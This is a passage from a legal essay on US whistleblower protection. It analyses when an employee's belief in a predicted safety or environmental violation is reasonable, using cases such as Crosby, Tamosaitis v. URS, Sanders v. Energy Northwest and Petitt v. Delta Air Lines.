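When a system already exists, the employee has evidence about it, and fewer steps separate the reported problem from a violation. If Guttman was right about the sampling, the authority was already breaking the rules, so he did not have to predict anything. Crosby had less evidence and was also further from a violation, so comparing the two cases cannot show which difference decided the outcome in Crosby.

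Other rulings at least show that a protected complaint may concern a future event. In *Timmons v. Franklin Electric Coop* (1998), an employee objected to a plan to bury four barrels of oil that he believed was contaminated and leaking. The company then sent the barrels to a disposal firm. The Administrative Review Board held that his complaint was protected and rejected the argument that the company had to bury the barrels first. The barrels already existed, he had reason to think they leaked, and the company had only to decide to bury them.

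*Abu-Hjeli v. Potomac Electric Power* is closer to *Crosby*, and the Secretary decided it five weeks later. An employee found statistical errors in three studies that the power company might use, among other things, to support a license for a future generating station. The company had prepared the studies voluntarily, and it corrected the errors when he pointed them out. The judge doubted that reporting the errors was protected activity. The Secretary disagreed, because the employee needed only a reasonable perception of a potential violation. How the studies would be used was still largely uncertain, but they were available to check, unlike Crosby's program.

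### The arithmetic of a chain

The Secretary did no calculation in *Crosby*, but simple arithmetic illustrates how quickly a chain of assumptions can weaken a prediction. The probability that every step happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If four independent steps each have a 50 percent chance, the probability of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 66 percent, so an employee could be nearly sure of every step and still be wrong about the outcome about one time in three.

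The steps are seldom independent in practice. A company careless enough to miss a bug in testing may also be careless about maintaining its detectors. In that case the later steps become more likely once the first has happened, and multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the danger.

The number of steps also depends partly on how someone describes them. "A bug survives the testing" could be one step with a 50 percent chance, or two steps with a 71 percent chance each, the programmer's mistake and the tester's failure to notice it. The employee's prediction is the same either way, but an employer's lawyer would presumably prefer the longer list. A prediction with many steps can also be likely, since ten steps at 99 percent each still give about 90 percent.

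The Secretary counted it against Crosby that he had not tied his fear to a particular device. Naming one would have given the company something to investigate, but a bug is less likely to cause trouble in one named detector than to cause trouble somewhere. Suppose a company plans ten separate systems, each with an independent 6 percent chance of causing a release. The chance of at least one release is a little under half, even though the employee could not say which system would be responsible.

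None of this settles how probable a violation must be. If "about to violate" means "more likely than not to violate", 66 percent is enough and 6 percent is not. But a 6 percent chance that a gas alarm will fail during a leak would worry most people who work nearby. The digest's account of *Crosby* does not mention how serious the harm might be, whereas *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal employee's case, treats likelihood as one factor among several. The same question arises for predictions about AI models, which often depend on a series of future events.

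### Too many steps, long odds or too little evidence

The phrase "too numerous and too speculative" could mean that Crosby made too many assumptions, that the assumptions were improbable, or that he had no evidence for them. An employee would have to correct each problem in a different way.

Two rulings lend some support to the idea that the number of assumptions mattered. In *Kesterson v. Y-12 Nuclear Weapons Plant* (1997), the Board recalled an earlier ruling, apparently *Crosby*, about a technical issue that "could only threaten the environment if many speculative events all occurred". In *Erickson v. EPA* (2006), it said that a complaint resting on "numerous assumptions and speculation" was not protected. Neither ruling set a maximum number of assumptions, and a maximum would be hard to set because a step can easily be divided in two.

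Low probability alone does not explain the result very well. Crosby's safest assumption was probably that the software had a bug, since almost any sizable program has some. It was doubtful whether this particular bug would lead to an illegal release of gas. The digest contains no estimate of that probability from the Secretary or either party.

Lack of evidence best fits the contrast the Secretary drew and several later decisions. In *Saporito v. Central Locating Services* (2006), an employee complained that flammable gas might have collected in three manholes his crew had opened, and that it could have ignited and polluted the air and water. The Board was willing to assume that manholes can collect explosive gas, but the employee still lost because he had no evidence that pollution would follow. His chain of events was shorter than Crosby's, yet one unsupported step was enough to defeat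 the claim.

The law can also protect a belief that is supported by evidence but disputed by the employer. In *Dodd v. Polysar Latex* (1994), a process engineer raised concerns about waste ponds that had tested flammable. The company disagreed with the test results and with his theory about their cause. The Secretary held that this disagreement did not make the engineer's position unreasonable, even if he had been tentative and uncertain about the law. *Dodd* is a more useful precedent than *Crosby* for an employee in a technical dispute, because Dodd's claim was scientifically contested, while Crosby's could not yet be tested.

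A hypothetical case separates the three explanations. Suppose the same programmers had written an earlier gas-detector program, and Crosby had records of it failing to sound the alarm in two of twenty tests. He would still need all four steps, and a 10 percent failure rate might be lower than he had assumed. But he would have had the kind of experience that Guttman and Dysert had. The Secretary's reasoning suggests that the records would have helped him, but it does not establish that they would have been enough, because he would still have needed grounds for expecting a leak.

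A rule that demands evidence of this kind gives the least protection at the planning stage, when a software fault is usually cheapest to prevent. Justice Pashman raised a similar problem in *Pierce* when he asked how long a doctor had to wait. The usual answer, that the employer may listen to an early warning as Potomac Electric did, does not help an employee whose employer would rather dismiss him.

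### A harm outside the statute: Stephenson v. NASA

The Board cited *Crosby* when it ruled against Judy Stephenson, but her complaint had a different defect. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's decision in *Stephenson v. National Aeronautics & Space Administration* (2000), she was a medical technologist who worked for a contractor, Martin Marietta, at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Texas. In November 1993 she was assembling devices to measure astronauts' blood pressure through a catheter in a vein. A local hospital sterilized the devices with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that damages chromosomes. Stephenson worried that some of the gas would stay in the devices and escape inside the space shuttle. She later raised the same concern about freon, which carried the ethylene oxide during sterilization. She also feared that the sterilization might fail and leave astronauts with infections.

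A NASA employee told Stephenson that a safety committee had approved the process and that all the ethylene oxide was removed. Unconvinced, she took her concerns to a NASA manager. A few days later, without permission, she put 75 of the devices next to the trash. NASA could no longer use them, and her employer reimbursed the agency about $4,700. In January 1994, after she briefly visited her old workroom, NASA barred her from the Space Center. She brought a claim under the Clean Air Act.

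In 1995 the Secretary let Stephenson's claim proceed because people reasonably perceive substances like ethylene oxide and freon as regulated by the Clean Air Act. After a hearing, the Board dismissed it. The act protects "ambient air", meaning outdoor air to which the public has access, but Stephenson testified about the health of astronauts, paid test subjects, her co-workers and herself. The Board found no testimony of "even a remote possibility" that a significant amount of ethylene oxide would reach the outdoor air. It added in a footnote that a shuttle in orbit is not in the Earth's atmosphere. She would have lost anyway, because the Board also found that NASA had acted because of her handling of the devices and her visit, not her complaints.

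The Board concluded that her concerns were not "grounded in conditions constituting reasonably perceived violations", the same wording it quoted from *Crosby*. That wording covers both a prediction with too little support and a harm that the statute does not address. The Board did not say that her fear for the astronauts was speculative, and the NASA project leader who first heard it conceded that she "was raising some very good points".

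One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the employee's fears came true. If Crosby's bug had led to a large release of toxic gas, at least one of his three statutes would probably have applied. If an astronaut had been poisoned in orbit, the Clean Air Act still would not have applied. Better evidence might therefore have saved Crosby's claim, but Stephenson would have been no closer to winning under that act even if she had proved beyond doubt that the devices were poisonous. Her difficulty came from the choice of statute, since other whistleblower laws can cover dangers to workers. In *Williams v. Mason & Hanger* (2002), for example, the Board said that the nuclear whistleblower law protects concerns about workers' exposure to radiation.

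An employee can be wrong about what a statute covers and still have a reasonable belief. In *Minard v. Nerco Delamar* (1994), a worker complained about dumped antifreeze and spilled oil, neither of which was classified as hazardous waste. The Secretary found his belief reasonable because an ordinary worker could not be expected to know the official list. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, a judge in a later case that cited *Crosby* accepted an employee's belief that releasing large quantities of argon would violate an environmental law, despite doubting that argon leaks were a hazard at all. Stephenson could not benefit from this tolerance because her concern was not about outdoor air.

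The Board may have stated its rule too broadly when it called potential emission into the outdoor air "the key to coverage". In *Knox v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2006), the Fourth Circuit pointed out that an employer can break some Clean Air Act rules, such as those on handling asbestos waste, without releasing anything outdoors. This point probably would not have helped Stephenson, because the one emission standard for ethylene oxide that the Board discussed did not apply to sterilization at hospitals.

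Both defects appeared in *McKoy v. North Fork Services* (2007), a case about the Plum Island Animal Disease Center. McKoy had told officials that colleagues were mishandling asbestos in a basement. The Board held that he did not reasonably believe at the time that the asbestos could reach the outdoor air, since he did not mention a possible ventilation fault until his hearing. He had also complained about security, testifying that he "could have" stolen dangerous material and got away with it. The Board called this complaint speculative. A theft of pathogens might well have harmed the environment, but he had no evidence that one was possible, and the center had elaborate measures to prevent it.

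## Two nuclear disputes: Tamosaitis v. URS and Sanders v. Energy Northwest

The environmental statutes in *Crosby* and *Stephenson* protected only complaints about particular kinds of pollution, but the nuclear industry's whistleblower law also covers actions that serve the general purpose of nuclear safety. The Ninth Circuit applied it to two disputes in Washington State in which managers disagreed about a problem everyone already knew about. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer who thought his project was closing a safety question too early, won the right to a jury trial. David Sanders, a maintenance manager who wanted a more severe grade for a safety report, lost without a trial. The court did not decide in either case whether the employee's technical judgment was reasonable.

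### The Energy Reorganization Act

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. In 1978 Congress added a section that forbids nuclear employers from retaliating against whistleblowers. It now protects several acts, including telling an employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, refusing to take part in one, and testifying. A catch-all clause at the end protects an employee who assists or participates "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the act or the Atomic Energy Act.

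The original section did not mention complaints to an employer, so most courts fitted them into the catch-all clause. One example, which also involved a disagreement among trained people, is the Eleventh Circuit's *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1995). In 1987, a foreman at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida told his crew that they could carry contaminated tools away from the tool box before a technician measured their radioactivity. Roy Nichols, a carpenter on the crew, thought safety procedures required the measurement at the tool box. Other workers were divided, and the radiation technicians had given conflicting instructions. Nichols raised the question with his foreman, the foreman's supervisor and several technicians. The technicians' shift supervisor eventually said he was right. A few weeks later, the foreman picked Nichols for a layoff.

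An administrative law judge thought that Nichols had only asked about the correct method. The Secretary of Labor disagreed, and the court upheld the Secretary. It accepted that general inquiries about safety are not protected, but said that Nichols had raised "particular, repeated concerns" and that questioning a supervisor's safety instructions was "tantamount to a complaint". The split among his colleagues did not count against him. *Bechtel* would support employees in contested disputes more strongly if the shift supervisor had sided with the foreman, because the court would then have had to protect a view that the plant's own expert rejected.

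### The mixing problem at Hanford

The Hanford site made plutonium for nuclear weapons for over forty years and still stores tens of millions of gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. According to Judge Berzon's opinion in *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014), a treatment plant still under construction would mix the waste with glass-forming materials at very high temperatures and let the mixture harden in steel containers. The Department of Energy hired Bechtel National to build the plant, and Bechtel hired URS as a subcontractor.

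Tamosaitis, a URS employee with a doctorate in engineering, became the project's research and technology manager in 2003. In *Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Tamosaitis (2011) compared the waste to thick ketchup. If the plant's tanks failed to keep it well mixed, plutonium particles could collect and start a nuclear chain reaction, or trapped hydrogen could explode. Workers would not be able to reach much of the equipment once the plant had started, so the designers had to get the design right the first time.

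A study of the plant had identified 28 technical issues, and by October 2009 the project had closed all but the mixing issue. Closure was an administrative step, and Tamosaitis said that much technical work could remain after it. He wanted to keep the mixing issue open until September 2010. Bechtel wanted to close it by June, and missing that date would have put a $6 million fee at risk.

Experts disagreed about whether the design needed more testing. Tamosaitis told the senators that Don Alexander, a scientist at the Department of Energy, warned in March 2010 that heavy solids could settle at the bottom of the tanks. Tamosaitis looked into this, concluded there were too few data, and recommended tests. Bechtel consulted the Savannah River National Laboratory, which reported in June that no testing was necessary. According to Tamosaitis, emails that surfaced later showed Bechtel pressing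 the laboratory for that answer. When a small group reviewed the closure on June 30, Alexander was the only member to object. Managers decided to close everything except the point he had raised.

After Bechtel announced the June closure, Tamosaitis brought a list of 50 environmental and safety concerns to a meeting. He also sent the list to Bill Gay, a URS manager, and emailed several of the project's consultants, hoping they would oppose the closure. Bechtel's project director wrote to Gay, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." Two days after Tamosaitis presented his list, a URS manager took his badge and phone and ordered him off the site. URS kept him employed but moved him to a basement office, where he supervised nobody. The companies denied retaliating. They said that his assignment had ended and that his email had offended the consultants (Fletcher, 2015, *Appeals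 Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case*).

### What the Ninth Circuit decided about Tamosaitis

The first of the Ninth Circuit's three rulings was procedural. A nuclear worker must complain to the Labor Department, but may go to federal court if the department has not decided the case within a year. The court held that each defendant must have had notice of the complaint for that full year. Tamosaitis had added the Department of Energy to his complaint only eleven months before suing, so the court dismissed the Energy Department. It also dismissed URS's parent company. His direct employer, URS Energy & Construction, stayed in the case. Tamosaitis had got the company's name slightly wrong, but it had understood whom he meant and answered him in detail.

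On causation, the trial judge had found that Bechtel alone was responsible for removing Tamosaitis. The Ninth Circuit held that when an employer acts against an employee to satisfy a customer, and knows that the customer wants to retaliate, the protected activity is a contributing factor in the employer's decision. A jury could also find that the transfer had harmed him, since he had overseen a $500 million program and was now losing $30,000 to $100,000 a year in bonuses.

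Finally, the court held that an employee who sues for money damages under the act has a constitutional right to a jury, although the act itself does not provide one. The court amended its opinion in March 2015, and Justia's short summary, *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc*, records the same results on notice and causation.

URS had stipulated that Tamosaitis engaged in protected activity and suffered retaliation for it, and argued only that it was not the company responsible. The court therefore did not rule on whether his belief was reasonable or who was right about the mixing. Berzon took the background facts largely from Tamosaitis's own complaint, as courts do at an early stage. *Tamosaitis* is a precedent on causation and procedure, and lawyers cannot cite it as a holding that a belief can be reasonable despite expert disagreement.

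The concession is still interesting, though URS may have made it for tactical reasons. The plant was years from opening, and an accident would have required a chain of events at least as long as the one in *Crosby*. But Tamosaitis's immediate point was that the project was declaring a question settled without enough data, and he could check that against an existing design and existing test results without having to predict an accident. This suggests that a report about inadequate testing is easier to defend than a forecast of the disaster that might result, even when the same fear motivates both.

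Later reviews supported him on the need for tests. In December 2010 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found that the testing so far could not show with confidence that the mixing system would work at full scale. In June 2011 it reported that the project's culture discouraged people from raising technical safety concerns. The government later halted construction of the part of the plant where the mixing would happen. Tamosaitis's lawyer told Fletcher in March 2015 that the tests he had argued for were finally under way and that the problem remained unsolved. That August, AECOM, which had bought URS, settled the case for $4.1 million before trial. All of this came after he had raised his concerns, and none of it shows that the original design would have caused an accident.

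### Sanders and the severity grade

Energy Northwest runs a nuclear power plant in Richland, Washington, where Sanders managed maintenance. According to Judge Leavy's majority opinion in *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016), an employee who notices a possible safety violation at the plant writes a "condition report", and a group of managers grades its severity. An "Alpha" report requires the most effort to review and correct, followed by "Bravo", "Charlie" and "Delta".

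In October 2010 several contractors in Sanders's department finished their work and did not return their access badges within the required seven days. The group graded the report a Bravo. Sanders and Bruce Pease, the head of security, argued over whose department should deal with it, and senior managers chose Sanders's. About two weeks later another report described one dismissed worker who had not returned his badge in time. The group first graded this a Bravo too, but Pease proposed a Charlie and management agreed. Sanders objected. The next day he told the plant manager that these were "lower standards than what we're expecting from the plant". He said he disagreed but would let the report go as a Charlie.

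Energy Northwest dismissed Sanders in April 2011, after nineteen years. It said he had improperly approved travel and expense payments to the father of his daughter's child. Sanders said he was dismissed for objecting to the grade. The trial judge ruled for the company without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed, two to one.

The majority contrasted Sanders with Nichols, the carpenter in *Bechtel*, and with an ironworker foreman in another Eleventh Circuit case who had complained about an unsafe fire procedure. Both had raised first-hand concerns, but Sanders learned of the missing badges only after someone else reported them. His employer already knew about the problem and was correcting it. Nothing suggested that a Charlie would go unrepaired, or that managers had overlooked, neglected or concealed a safety concern. The grades reflected the managers' collective opinion, and Sanders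 had given his own opinion and then deferred to theirs. The majority concluded that his "single expression of a difference of opinion" about one report lacked "a sufficient nexus to a concrete, ongoing safety concern".

The majority held that Sanders's objection was not the kind of act the law protects, so it did not matter whether his belief was reasonable. It also used "difference of opinion" differently from the New Jersey courts, which had applied the phrase to employees like Pierce who had no outside standard to cite. Sanders could point to federal rules that required Energy Northwest to control access to its plant, and nobody disputed that the worker had kept his badge too long.

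Judge Graber, dissenting, argued that the majority had invented its requirements, because the act does not say that management must have overlooked or hidden a problem, or that the problem must be concrete and ongoing. In her view, an employee who insists on a faster or more complete solution to a known safety problem is plainly acting to carry out the law's purposes. She pointed out that Nichols, too, had complained about how his employer handled a risk it had already identified. She also thought the majority had read the facts in the company's favor, which a court may not do when it denies an employee a trial. Sanders had begun and ended his statement to the plant manager by disagreeing, and Pease had told him, "That's twice and I owe you one."

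Graber has the better argument about the statute. The majority's emphasis on first-hand knowledge also fits poorly with the Labor Department's guidance. OSHA gives the example of a technician whose written report about a ladder left in a high-radiation area qualified under the catch-all clause, although the technician had heard about the ladder from someone else. The department's digest of nuclear cases has a heading stating that a disclosure "need not be unique, unknown or substantial". The majority's best defense is that it limited its conclusion to "these facts", which were minor. A court could follow *Sanders* and still protect a manager who objected to a low grade for a cracked cooling pipe, if the grade meant that nobody would repair the pipe before the reactor restarted. None of the rulings discussed here decided such a case.

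### Definitively and specifically

The trial judge in *Sanders* had relied on a stricter-sounding formula from the Sixth Circuit's decision in *American Nuclear Resources v. Department of Labor* (1998), under which an employee's acts "must implicate safety definitively and specifically". The employee in that case had complained about an isolated incident and had not alleged that the company was ignoring safety procedures. The Sixth Circuit declined to protect an "incidental inquiry or superficial suggestion". The Ninth Circuit majority cited the decision to support its own phrase about concrete, ongoing concerns but did not repeat the formula. Graber noted that the Sixth Circuit had described such concerns only as typical of protected acts. The Sixth Circuit also said that a single act or inquiry can qualify if it is closely enough connected to safety.

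According to OSHA, the formula separates complaints that focus on nuclear safety from those related to it "only in a vague or speculative way". OSHA gives the example of a janitor who refuses to enter parts of a plant and will say only that "it just isn't safe", which the employer cannot investigate. A different example comes from Sanders's case, where he had also recommended changes to the badge procedure that would save time and money. He argued that the changes concerned safety because they affected who could enter the plant. The trial judge replied that if savings made a proposal a matter of safety, any cost-cutting suggestion would qualify, since the company could spend the money on safety programs.

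Read this way, the formula does not require an employee who identifies an exact practice to be certain that it will ever hurt anyone. In *Williams v. Mason & Hanger*, the Administrative Review Board said that a concern must relate to a specific "practice, condition, directive or occurrence", but that the employee need not prove that a nuclear incident would otherwise occur. In *Tipton v. Indiana Michigan Power* (2006), a worker had repeatedly asked for the letter he needed before he could exceed the NRC's overtime limits. The company called this a request for paperwork, but the Board called it a safety complaint because the limits existed to keep tired staff from making mistakes with the reactor.

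The Board has nevertheless had doubts about the "definitively and specifically" requirement, which it had already abandoned for securities fraud cases in *Sylvester*. The Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2013) summarizes *Hoffman v. NextEra Energy*, in which the assistant operations manager of a nuclear plant complained about staffing and maintenance. The Board agreed with the judge that eight of his complaints did not definitively and specifically concern nuclear safety. In a footnote, it acknowledged "some concern about the propriety" of the requirement but left the question for another case, because Hoffman would have lost under any alternative it might consider.

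*Sylvester* does not settle that question, since it rejected the formula partly because the securities law has no catch-all clause. There may therefore be a stronger case for keeping the formula in nuclear cases. It is less obviously relevant when an employee tells an employer about an alleged violation, because the act now protects such reports separately.

### After the employer investigates

An employer's answer to a safety concern can end the employee's legal protection. OSHA's guide gives the example of a nuclear plant worker who has seen dust at his work site and learned that the previous shift wore masks there. He asks for a mask, the employer refuses, and he stops work. The law protects him if he reasonably believes the dust is dangerous. The foreman then tests the air, finds no detectable radioactive contamination, and tells him so. If the worker still refuses to work because he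 doubts the test, he loses protection unless he has reasonable grounds for the doubt, based on his expertise or other knowledge about sources of contamination.

The rule on refusing unsafe work comes from *Pensyl v. Catalytic* (1984), a decision by the Secretary of Labor that the U.S. Department of Labor quotes. The nuclear law had no provision on refusing to work, so the Secretary borrowed from mine safety law, which Congress had used as a model. A worker may refuse when he reasonably believes that conditions are unsafe. The refusal loses protection once responsible managers, and government inspectors if appropriate, have investigated, found the conditions safe and "adequately explained" this to the worker. The Secretary added that a worker may not refuse a job simply because he thinks another method would be better.

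Whether an employer explains its decision to workers matters as much as whether it investigates their concern. In *Sutherland v. Spray Systems* (1996), experienced workers refused to use a new supervisor's method for removing asbestos from a school because they feared it might endanger the children. The refusal was protected even though the job turned out to meet federal and industry standards, because management had never properly told the workers why the change was suitable. In *Wilson v. Bechtel Construction* (1988), the Secretary held that a worker who keeps asking general questions the employer has already answered is in a weaker position.

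The Administrative Review Board's *Eltzroth v. Amersham Medi-Physics, Inc* (1999) shows how hard it can be to judge whether an answer is adequate. Ted Eltzroth had a degree in engineering physics but no specialist training in radiation. In February 1997 Amersham hired him to inspect small radioactive pellets. On his second day he put a radiation detector inside one of the leaded gloves and found radiation getting through. He refused to continue, and that night he calculated that the radiation near the pellets was 1 to 1.5 rads an hour. He understood the annual limit to be 75.

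Amersham's supervisor and radiation safety officer spoke to Eltzroth three times over two days. They told him that the gloves reduced his exposure to well below the legal limits, and that the detector was a very sensitive instrument for finding contamination, not for measuring doses. The officer offered him documents, but Eltzroth did not ask to see them. According to the supervisor, Eltzroth then said that he would not do the work unless the company reduced his exposure to zero. Amersham dismissed him.

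The Board agreed that Eltzroth's first refusal was reasonable but held that it lost protection once the company had answered him. It added that no regulation entitled him to a workplace without radiation. Judge Brown, who later wrote separately in *Sylvester*, dissented. The company had told Eltzroth that inspectors handled 10 to 30 pellets at a time, but his trainer's memorandum showed that he had worked with a batch of 80. The safety officer acknowledged at the hearing that Eltzroth's calculations could be right for a large enough batch. State inspectors later found that no employee had received an excessive dose, so Eltzroth was probably wrong about the danger. Brown's objection still has force, because the company's answer about 30 pellets did not explain why a batch of 80 was safe.

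Hoffman's case also requires an employee to give the employer a chance to answer. After an electrical disturbance shut down two reactors, his plant's general manager set a goal of restarting them within 12 hours. Hoffman thought this unsafe and resigned by email in protest, but by then the company had extended the goal to 24 hours. The Board upheld a finding that he could not reasonably believe the plant would restart unsafely. Many people would have had to take part in an unsafe restart, the NRC was watching, and colleagues with similar experience understood the 12 hours as a target, not an order. Hoffman also had not checked whether the plan was still in effect. Agreement among colleagues was only one of several reasons, so *Hoffman* does not establish that an employee's belief is unreasonable just because no colleague shares it.

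These rulings concern refusals to work, including Hoffman's decision to resign. They do not establish that a report loses protection when the employer replies to it. In *Eltzroth*, the Board treated the complaints as protected and upheld the dismissal because the employee continued to refuse the work. An explanation could still make a later report unreasonable, as the regulator's permission did in *Hindsman*.

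Applied by analogy, the rule would probably not have hurt Tamosaitis's case, even if URS had contested his belief. The Savannah River report, much like the foreman's air test, was the expert answer to his concern, and it said more testing was unnecessary. But he had decades of industrial experience, he had examined the data himself, and a government scientist shared his worry. OSHA's example allows grounds of that kind. A technician who had only a general distrust of Bechtel would have had more difficulty showing that the belief was reasonable.

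### Comparing the two employees

URS conceded the point on which Sanders lost, and any comparison of the two cases has to allow for that. Tamosaitis still looks stronger on first-hand knowledge. He had run the research department for seven years and had led the mixing program for part of the period in dispute, while Sanders was responding to someone else's report. But Tamosaitis did not discover the whole problem himself, because he was partly following up Alexander's warning.

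The two complaints differ less in specificity than it seems. Tamosaitis had 50 points, but Sanders's complaint was also clear, since it concerned one badge, one report and one grade. The majority objected that the grade had only a slight connection to any danger, so a longer memorandum about the same badge would hardly have helped him.

The cases are harder to reconcile on persistence. Tamosaitis raised issues for months, while Sanders objected over two days and accepted the decision. The majority held this partly against Sanders, yet Eltzroth lost because he would not accept his employer's decision. The two results are consistent only if reporting a concern is distinguished from refusing assigned work. On the reasoning of these cases, the safest course for an employee is to keep reporting the concern while doing the work. It still seems odd to give a manager less protection because he recorded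 his disagreement and then cooperated.

Both employers already knew about the problem. The mixing issue was on an official list of 28, and everyone on the project had heard of it. The dispute was over whether Bechtel could declare the issue closed, and a fee depended on the answer. Energy Northwest intended to deal with the missing badge under either grade. The sound part of the majority's reasoning in *Sanders*, if there is one, is that an internal disagreement concerns safety when its outcome may determine whether anyone fixes the problem. That principle would have covered Tamosaitis, but the Ninth Circuit has not stated it in those terms.

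## A pilot's report on airline safety management: Petitt v. Delta Air Lines

Tamosaitis and Sanders each argued about a problem that their employer had already identified. Karlene Petitt, a pilot at Delta Air Lines, made a broader complaint. In January 2016, she told two executives that the airline's system for finding and reporting hazards was not working. She did not predict a particular accident or point to a faulty part. Seven weeks later, Delta decided to send her for a psychiatric examination.

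Petitt won a retaliation case under AIR21, the federal aviation whistleblower law, which covers reports that someone has broken a safety rule. Her general worry about the airline could qualify because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a rule on safety management itself.

### What AIR21 requires

The Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21) became law in April 2000. It protects an employee who gives her employer or the federal government information about "any violation or alleged violation" of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on air carrier safety. It also protects an employee who is about to give such information, if the employer knows she is about to do so. In *Sewade v. Halo-Flight* (2015), the Administrative Review Board said that the employee's belief in a violation must be subjectively and objectively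 reasonable.

AIR21's wording covers reports of a violation, so an employee who thinks her airline is unsafe still needs a rule that it may be breaking. The law firm FordHarrison describes another AIR21 claim against Delta that failed partly because the judge found that the employee had no objectively reasonable belief that anyone had violated a federal aviation regulation.

### The email, the report and the referral

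Most of the facts come from Judge Scott Morris's ruling, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020). Petitt had been flying for almost 40 years and was qualified on eight types of airliner. She joined Delta through its 2008 merger with Northwest Airlines, noticed that the two companies treated safety differently, and studied Delta's safety culture in her doctoral research.

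That research included safety management systems (SMS), the organized programs airlines use to find and address hazards before they cause an accident. FAA regulations required airlines to have an approved SMS by January 2018. Delta had applied for approval by 2016 and received it in 2017.

In early November 2015, Petitt heard Delta's chief executive tell a safety conference that any employee could stop the airline's operations for safety reasons. On November 3 she emailed her regional director, Phil Davis, to say that her experience had been different. Delta's "open door policy", she wrote, "actually creates a punitive response if you go through it". She said that fear-based tactics had no place in a safety management system (SMS) and asked to meet Jim Graham and Steve Dickson, who ran flight operations.

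Graham received a copy on November 9 and suggested to a colleague the same day that Delta consider a "Section 15", the procedure in the pilots' union contract for checking whether a pilot is medically fit to fly. He reasoned that if Petitt "cannot embrace and understand the reasons behind our actions", she might not make safe decisions in flight. He later said he had been thinking of her repeated breaches of the company's social media policy, but he could name only two, and neither had led to discipline. Around this time another Seattle pilot, Jud Crain, warned Petitt that she risked a Section 15 if she handed in the longer report she was preparing.

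She gave Graham and Dickson that report, which ran to 43 pages, on January 28, 2016. It alleged, among other things, that:

- Delta pressed pilots to fly while fatigued;
- staff had falsified training records;
- simulator sessions did not follow the proper protocol, and training manuals contained errors;
- pilots of the Airbus A330 lacked confidence in flying it by hand;
- managers used line checks, in which a check pilot observes a crew on a flight, to punish people who complained.

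Delta sent Kelley Nabors, an equal opportunity manager with no flying experience, to interview Petitt on March 8. A company lawyer, Christopher Puckett, had written the questions, several of which were about compliance with FAA rules. The interview left Nabors worried about Petitt's state of mind, partly because Petitt seemed to fear that people at Delta would harm her. On March 17 Graham decided to begin the Section 15 process, and five days later Davis told Petitt that she could no longer fly for the airline.

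### Three medical opinions

David Altman, the psychiatrist who examined Petitt for Delta, produced a 366-page report in December 2016. He diagnosed bipolar disorder, which disqualifies a pilot from holding any FAA medical certificate. At the hearing he suggested that her ability to combine a career with raising three small children was a sign of mania. Morris thought Altman had confused "an industrious mother" with a manic one and gave his opinion very little weight.

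Petitt then went to the Mayo Clinic, where a panel of doctors concluded in February 2017 that she had no psychiatric disorder. One of them, Dr. Steinkraus, wrote that the evidence instead supported "an organizational/corporate effort to remove this pilot from the rolls". The union contract required a third doctor to settle the disagreement. Andrew Huff, the doctor both sides had accepted, agreed with the Mayo Clinic in September 2017, and Delta put Petitt back on flying duty. By Morris's count, the process took 21 months.

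The doctors disagreed about the pilot's diagnosis, not the airline's safety, and Morris did not use their opinions to decide whether her concerns were reasonable. Even a correct diagnosis would not have shown whether her concerns were reasonable, because an employee who is ill can still make a reasonable report.

### How the judge found her belief reasonable

OSHA dismissed Petitt's complaint in 2018 for lack of evidence. She asked for a hearing, which opened in March 2019. A month before it opened, Delta conceded that the January report was protected activity, the issue that matters most here, as the employer had in *Tamosaitis*. Morris added in a footnote that he would have reached the same conclusion. He matched the report's main complaints to particular FAA regulations on safety management, pilots' duty hours and rest, and training.

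Morris still had to decide for himself whether the November 3 email was protected. The question mattered because Graham first proposed the Section 15 after seeing the email, more than two months before Petitt delivered her report. The email was also harder to judge because it said little about flying and a good deal about how managers had treated her. Morris acknowledged that her safety concerns sometimes blended with personnel matters.

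He readily accepted that Petitt was sincere. She had repeated and expanded the same complaints in her report, and she testified that Delta was breaking the principles of its own safety program. He found her belief objectively reasonable because witnesses had testified to her skill as a pilot and other people shared her concerns.

Those grounds are weaker than one might expect. Flying skill is modest evidence that someone can judge an organization. Her doctoral research on airline safety culture would have been better evidence, but Morris did not mention it at this point. To show that others agreed with her, he cited testimony including that of Kenneth Watts, a captain who believed that Northwest had subjected him to retaliatory line checks. Elsewhere in the decision, Morris gave Watts's testimony little weight and called Watts's statements about line checks "too collateral to the issues".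 A second captain, Patrick Harney, had only heard reports of such checks at Delta.

Still, agreement among colleagues is relevant evidence, and in *Hoffman* it counted against the employee. Morris did not ask whether Petitt had been right. His reasoning about her belief does not rely on the FAA's findings on her complaints about duty hours, which the agency reported in the summer of 2016, well after she had made them.

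The Board affirmed in March 2022 that the email was protected. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's summary, the Board noted that Petitt had raised concerns about compliance with the SMS program and had asked for a meeting to discuss a purported violation. The Board emphasized that AIR21 covers an employee who is "about to provide" information, so an employer that learns a critical report is coming cannot avoid the law by acting against the employee before it arrives. The Board reviewed Morris's finding under a lenient standard, asking only whether substantial evidence supported it.

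### From a broad worry to a possible violation

When described as a danger, Petitt's concern has the same weakness as Crosby's. The concern is that pilots are afraid to report problems, so some hazard will go unreported and uncorrected and eventually contribute to a crash, but nobody could say which hazard, which aircraft or when.

The SMS regulation made most of that chain unnecessary. Morris reasoned that an SMS requires a strong "reporting culture", in which employees can raise safety problems freely, and that an open-door policy is part of such a culture. If managers punished employees for using that policy, Delta was failing to meet the regulation's requirements, whether or not an accident followed. Petitt was describing conduct that was already happening, so she did not have to predict anything.

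Graham himself had supplied much of this reasoning when he testified that the SMS program required a robust reporting culture and that an open-door policy was one component. As with the benzene memorandum in *Mehlman*, the employer's own evidence helped connect the employee's complaint to an outside standard.

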